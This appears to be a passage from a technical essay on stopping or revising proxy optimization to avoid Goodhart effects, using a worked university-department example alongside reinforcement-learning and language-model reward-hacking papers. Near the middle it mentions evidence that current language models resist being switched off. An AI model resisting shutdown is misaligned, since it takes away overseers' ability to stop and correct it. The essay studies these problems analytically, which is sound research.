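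Stopping early also reduces how much utility is worth giving up for an inquiry, because the alternative to the inquiry is better. From (2, 2), the limit drops from 2.40 to 0.64. An inquiry that uses up 1 unit of utility would leave the department with 5.64, which is more than it gets by maximizing the count but less than the 6 it gets by stopping. From (3, 3), the limit drops from 0.64 to 0.06. These figures assume that the department can find out when to stop without losing any utility.

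The best time to stop also depends on the route. A careless department at (2, 2) might let significance fall to zero while papers rise only to 2.5, and put its spare resources into papers later. The paper count rises throughout, but true utility drops from 4 to 2.5 before climbing to 4.25. The best place to stop on this route is the end, and a department that stopped when utility first fell would miss the small gain.

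### Stopping when true utility falls

Neth suggests "chill optimization", in which the decision maker builds the best proxy available, optimizes it, stops if true utility starts to fall, and then looks for a better proxy. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, not by how much. Neth concedes that the strategy may never reach the best state. It may not even improve on the status quo, since true utility can fall from the first step.

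Revising the proxy works very well in the example. Starting from (2, 2), the department uses paper count as its proxy until it reaches (4, 2) and notices that its research is starting to get worse. It then switches its proxy to significance. Significance rises, papers fall, and true utility climbs from 6 to 6.64 at (3.32, 3.32), then starts to drop again. The department has found the best feasible state without quantifying the quality of its research. But it had to measure significance well enough to pursue it, and significance was hard to measure in the first place.

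A delay in measuring true utility can turn a gain into a loss. Suppose the department at (3, 3) uses up its spare resources in the first year, gives up one unit of significance in each later year, and learns how good its research was a year late. True utility first falls in the second year. The department finds out in the third, when it is at (4.17, 1) and has an actual loss of 0.83. With a two-year delay, it would already be at the proxy optimum when it found out. Delay matters less when changes are easy to undo, as when a programmer can restore an earlier version of a program. The department may not be able to rehire the careful researchers who left.

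Outside events can also mislead the department. An event like the flood in the laboratory may lower true utility while optimizing the proxy still helps, so the department stops too soon. A generous new grant could hide the damage done by the count, so the department continues too long. An A/B test avoids both mistakes because outside events affect both groups of users. A single department has no second group, and similar departments elsewhere differ from it in other ways, so comparing itself with them is only a partial substitute.

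Features that nobody observes are a harder problem. Suppose again that originality matters too, and that the department starts at (2, 2, 2) and judges its research by papers plus significance. Using up the spare resources brings it to (3.58, 2, 2) and raises true utility from 6 to 7.58. If it then gives up originality for papers, it reaches (3.91, 2, 0). The department sees papers plus significance rise from 5.58 to 5.91, but true utility falls from 7.58 to 5.91, slightly below where it began. Under the rule, the department stops only when it starts to give up significance, and by then it has lost all its originality.

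Finally, Neth's model leaves out the legal or other reasons an institution may have to continue with a failing proxy. A university that has written paper counts into its contracts should judge the count by the loss of 1.75 at the end rather than the gain of 0.58 along the way. It could still limit the optimization beforehand, for example by ignoring papers beyond a fixed number. The limits on AI capabilities that Marklund and colleagues recommend also restrict optimization in advance. Stopping an AI system means switching it off, and Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist this, though it is unclear how much of the resistance is role-play.

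*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule of this kind on a simulated computing platform that trains language models. In many of the simulated runs, training raises a proxy, the score from a learned model of human preferences. A separate quality score, measured at intervals, stands in for true utility. The rule ends a run after two consecutive falls in the quality score and keeps the best version saved so far, so the delay in stopping wastes computing time but doesn't make the result worse.

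About 60% of the preference-trained runs were set up to peak and then decline, and the rest to keep improving. The rule stopped 99% of the declining runs and only 1.5% of the improving ones. Stopping every preference-trained run at a fixed point would have cut short 64.5% of the improving runs. A rule that stopped runs when the training loss leveled off, regardless of quality, stopped only 38% of the declining runs.

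The rule hardly ever stopped a run when it waited for four falls. Measuring quality after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing, while measuring after every 30% saved less than 1%. The simulation is favourable to the rule because the declines follow one basic shape and the quality score is correct apart from noise. A score that omitted something important would fail in the same way as papers plus significance.

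### Computing a stopping point without observing true utility

Neth compares chill optimization to an earlier rule from Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues' *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). That rule also stops early, but it requires a limit on how much the proxy and true utility can differ, instead of requiring someone to watch true utility.

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly chooses actions, and a reward function scores each action in each situation. Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later actions less. The policy's total reward is the sum of these frequencies weighted by their scores. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in the space of possible frequencies, and the angle between two directions measures how much the functions disagree. If the angle is zero, the two functions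 rank all policies the same way.

The achievable frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Optimization moves straight in the proxy's direction until it reaches a face, then slides along it. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90°, the first stretch increases both rewards. Each time optimization changes direction, the true reward may start to fall.

Suppose the designer knows that this angle is at most θ. The rule is to stop as soon as the next step satisfies

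(rise in proxy reward) / (distance moved) < sin θ · ‖R₁‖,

where ‖R₁‖ is how fast the proxy rises when the agent moves straight in its direction. If θ is 30°, optimization stops when the proxy rises at less than half that rate. The next step would then lower at least one of the reward functions that could be the true one. Before that point, no function within the angle can have fallen, so actual loss is never positive. If the proxy's rate of increase keeps declining along the path, as it does when each step takes the steepest route, the stopping point also has the best worst-case true reward of any point on the path.

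The department's example has the same geometry, because x + y is a weighted sum of the features and the feasible set is convex. The proxy points along the papers axis and true utility points diagonally, so the angle between them is 45° and sin θ is 0.71. Starting from (1, 4), the department gains 0.97 papers per unit of distance when it first reaches the limit of its budget. The rate drops to 0.71 at (3.32, 3.32), so a department that uses the correct angle stops at the best state.

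If the department cautiously allows for an angle of 60°, it stops sooner, at (2.87, 3.66), and gives up 0.11. If it wrongly assumes 30°, it overshoots to (3.66, 2.87) and gives up the same amount. Only the first mistake preserves the guarantee. Karwowski and colleagues warn that if the assumed angle is too small, the outcome can be as bad as full optimization in the worst case. They suggest estimating the angle from the data used to learn the proxy, or from expert judgements of the true reward, which brings back some of the work of measurement.

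The rule was tested in small simulated environments, such as grids and randomly generated decision problems. Without it, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. With it, true reward never fell, but stopping lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the kind of environment.

The sacrifice varied widely around these averages. In the random environments, the median was only about 0.1%, while in grids with a cliff along one edge it was over 40%. In some cases stopping early increased the final reward. Karwowski and colleagues also fitted a line to the cases where full optimization lowered true reward from its peak. The fit is loose, but it suggests that stopping was worthwhile on average only if it avoided a drop of more than about a fifth of the full range of true reward. The department's drop from 6.58 to 4.25 is 35% of its range, so stopping would be well worthwhile.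 When a proxy would cause only a small drop, the cautious rule may lose more true reward than it saves.

A later paper, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), studies methods in which a language model produces several answers and a proxy helps select one. It proves, under its assumptions, that expected true reward has at most one peak as selection gets stronger, so the right place to stop is where expected true reward first starts to fall. The paper's algorithm, HedgeTune, calculates this point using a sample of true rewards, which it needs only once, for calibration. In Wahi's example with five possible outputs, expected true reward peaks at 0.68, more than twice its starting level, when the proxy selects among 8 sampled outputs.

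### Changing the proxy at intervals

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose revising the proxy before optimizing it does harm. At regular intervals, a person looks at the current state and either switches the optimizer off, keeps the proxy, or replaces it.

If the optimizer can raise the proxy in any way, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately, because before the first inspection it might destroy a huge amount of a feature the proxy doesn't mention for a tiny gain in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient optimizer, which lowers unmentioned features only to free resources for the proxy and changes no feature more than necessary.

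The choice of proxy then depends on each feature's sensitivity, the true utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. Suppose the proxy covers the most sensitive features and gives them the same tradeoffs as true utility. A small efficient increase in the proxy then also raises true utility, because resources move to features where they add more of it. The person has to intervene often enough that the state doesn't change much between inspections. True utility is guaranteed to improve until an omitted feature becomes as sensitive as those in the proxy.

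The optimizer can reach that point before it reaches the best state. In the content recommendation system, sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ), so the scarcest features are the most sensitive. At (1, 1, 7, 7), a proxy with two features should cover revenue and engagement quality. If the optimizer takes all the resources it needs from diversity, it reaches (4.12, 4.12, 4.12, 7). Three features are now equally sensitive, so a two-feature proxy no longer guarantees an improvement. True utility there is 19.37, and the remaining ideal loss is 0.63.

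To reach the best state, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a different proxy, made up of the most and least sensitive features, and keep all other features constant. They prove that repeating this leads to the highest feasible true utility. The proof assumes Compactness, that true utility has no increasing returns, and that costs don't grow more slowly as features rise. True utility can then stop rising only when all the sensitivities are equal, which happens only at the best state.

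In the example this takes two rounds:

| Round | Features in the proxy | State afterwards (A, B, C, D) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (1, 1, 7, 7) | 16 |
| 1 | Revenue (A) and diversity (C) | (5, 1, 5, 7) | 18 |
| 2 | Engagement quality (B) and well-being (D) | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |

Keeping revenue and engagement quality as the proxy until the end would have brought true utility down to 14.14.

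Neth objects that this scheme requires the measurements that the proxy was meant to avoid. People must be able to measure every feature, because any of them may need to enter the proxy. Finding the sensitivities also involves measuring true utility, and it is difficult to hold the other features constant if nobody can measure them. Neth still thinks it is often right to change the proxy over time, and mentions using several proxies at once, but even a set of proxies can miss a feature that nobody can measure.

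The objection is decisive if some feature can't be measured at all. The second round in the example depends on community well-being, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe as extremely challenging to measure. But to choose the next pair, the designer only needs to know which features are most and least worth more resources, not the exact sensitivities. The scheme also divides one large measurement problem into smaller ones. If each round requires its own measurements, each is worth up to 2. If measuring diversity takes 1 and measuring well-being takes 3, the designer should complete the first round and stop at 18.

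### Paying for one observation at a time

Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, first presented at a workshop in 2016, study a decision maker who can buy measurements one by one. In each round, the decision maker chooses one of several actions whose average rewards are unknown, and receives the reward without seeing it. Seeing it costs c. The aim is to minimize the expected value of

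Σₜ (μ* − Rₜ + cQₜ),

where μ* is the average reward of the best action, Rₜ is the reward received in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the decision maker pays to see it and 0 otherwise. On average, this adds up the ideal loss in every round and the cost of all the measurements.

When the number of rounds is fixed, the best strategy is to buy observations for some number of rounds and then stop permanently. Someone who skips an observation knows no more in the next round than before and has fewer rounds left to use anything they might learn, so if an observation wasn't worth buying in one round, it won't be worth buying in a later one.

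An observation is worth buying if its expected value exceeds its price, c, but that value must include the value of any later observations it might lead to. Suppose the department chooses projects by an old method that it knows succeeds 70% of the time. A new method has a success rate of either 80% or 20%, and the two are equally likely. Each success is worth 1, and the department must pay a panel to find out whether a project succeeded.

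If the new method succeeds once, its expected success rate rises from 50% to 68%. That is still below 70%, so a single observation can't lead the department to switch and has no value by itself. After two successes, the expected rate is 76%, and switching makes sense.

Suppose 100 projects remain after two tests. The department could test the new method once, test it again if the first project succeeds, and switch if both projects succeed. On average, this plan gains 2.2 from better projects later and loses 0.21 from weaker ones during the tests. It needs 1.5 observations on average, so it is worthwhile if each costs less than about 1.33. With only 10 projects remaining, the gain would be 0.22, which barely exceeds the loss even if the observations are free.

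Krueger and colleagues warn that rules which look only one step ahead stop too soon for this reason. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) gives the general rule, which is to stop when the value of stopping now is at least the expected value of continuing, assuming sensible stopping decisions later. This rule is correct but can be very hard to compute, because every possible result leads to a new decision.

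*Cost-Aware Stopping for Freeze-Thaw Bayesian Optimization* (2026) studies how long to keep training several candidate models when training can be paused and resumed. It finds that a rule that looks only one step ahead is exactly right if, once the rule calls for stopping, no further step could lead to a situation where it would call for continuing. The department's tests violate this condition, since a first success would make the second test worth buying.

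Krueger and colleagues suggest a simpler approximation. The decision maker estimates how many observations, m, it would take to bring the second-best action level with the current favourite, and pays if

c · m < α · (expected regret from committing to the favourite now),

where α is a number chosen in advance. This takes account of the whole series of observations needed for a change of mind. In simulations with 10,000 rounds, the rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it was more reliable across different measurement costs.

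If every plan passes through the same situation, as every game of chess starts from the same position, knowing the reward for that situation doesn't help in choosing between plans. For example, a department that has to write an annual report shouldn't pay to find out how valuable the report is, unless the answer would also tell it something about its other work. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) develops the problem further by relating it to decision models that plan for how the agent's own beliefs will change.

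An appendix by Karwowski and colleagues describes an agent that alternates between optimizing a proxy and revising it. The agent optimizes the proxy until it meets the angle test's stopping condition. It consults an expensive source of information about the true reward only at that point, and receives a better proxy and a smaller limit on the angle. It then resumes optimizing until it meets the stopping condition again. If repeated consultations shrink the angle towards zero, the agent reaches the best policy after a finite number of them.

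The scheme ignores the cost of each consultation, but the ideal loss at the current state is the most that all the remaining consultations together could gain. When the department stops at (4, 2), it should spend no more than 0.64 in total on further consultations. At (3.58, 3) the limit is 0.06, so almost any consultation would cost more than it could gain.
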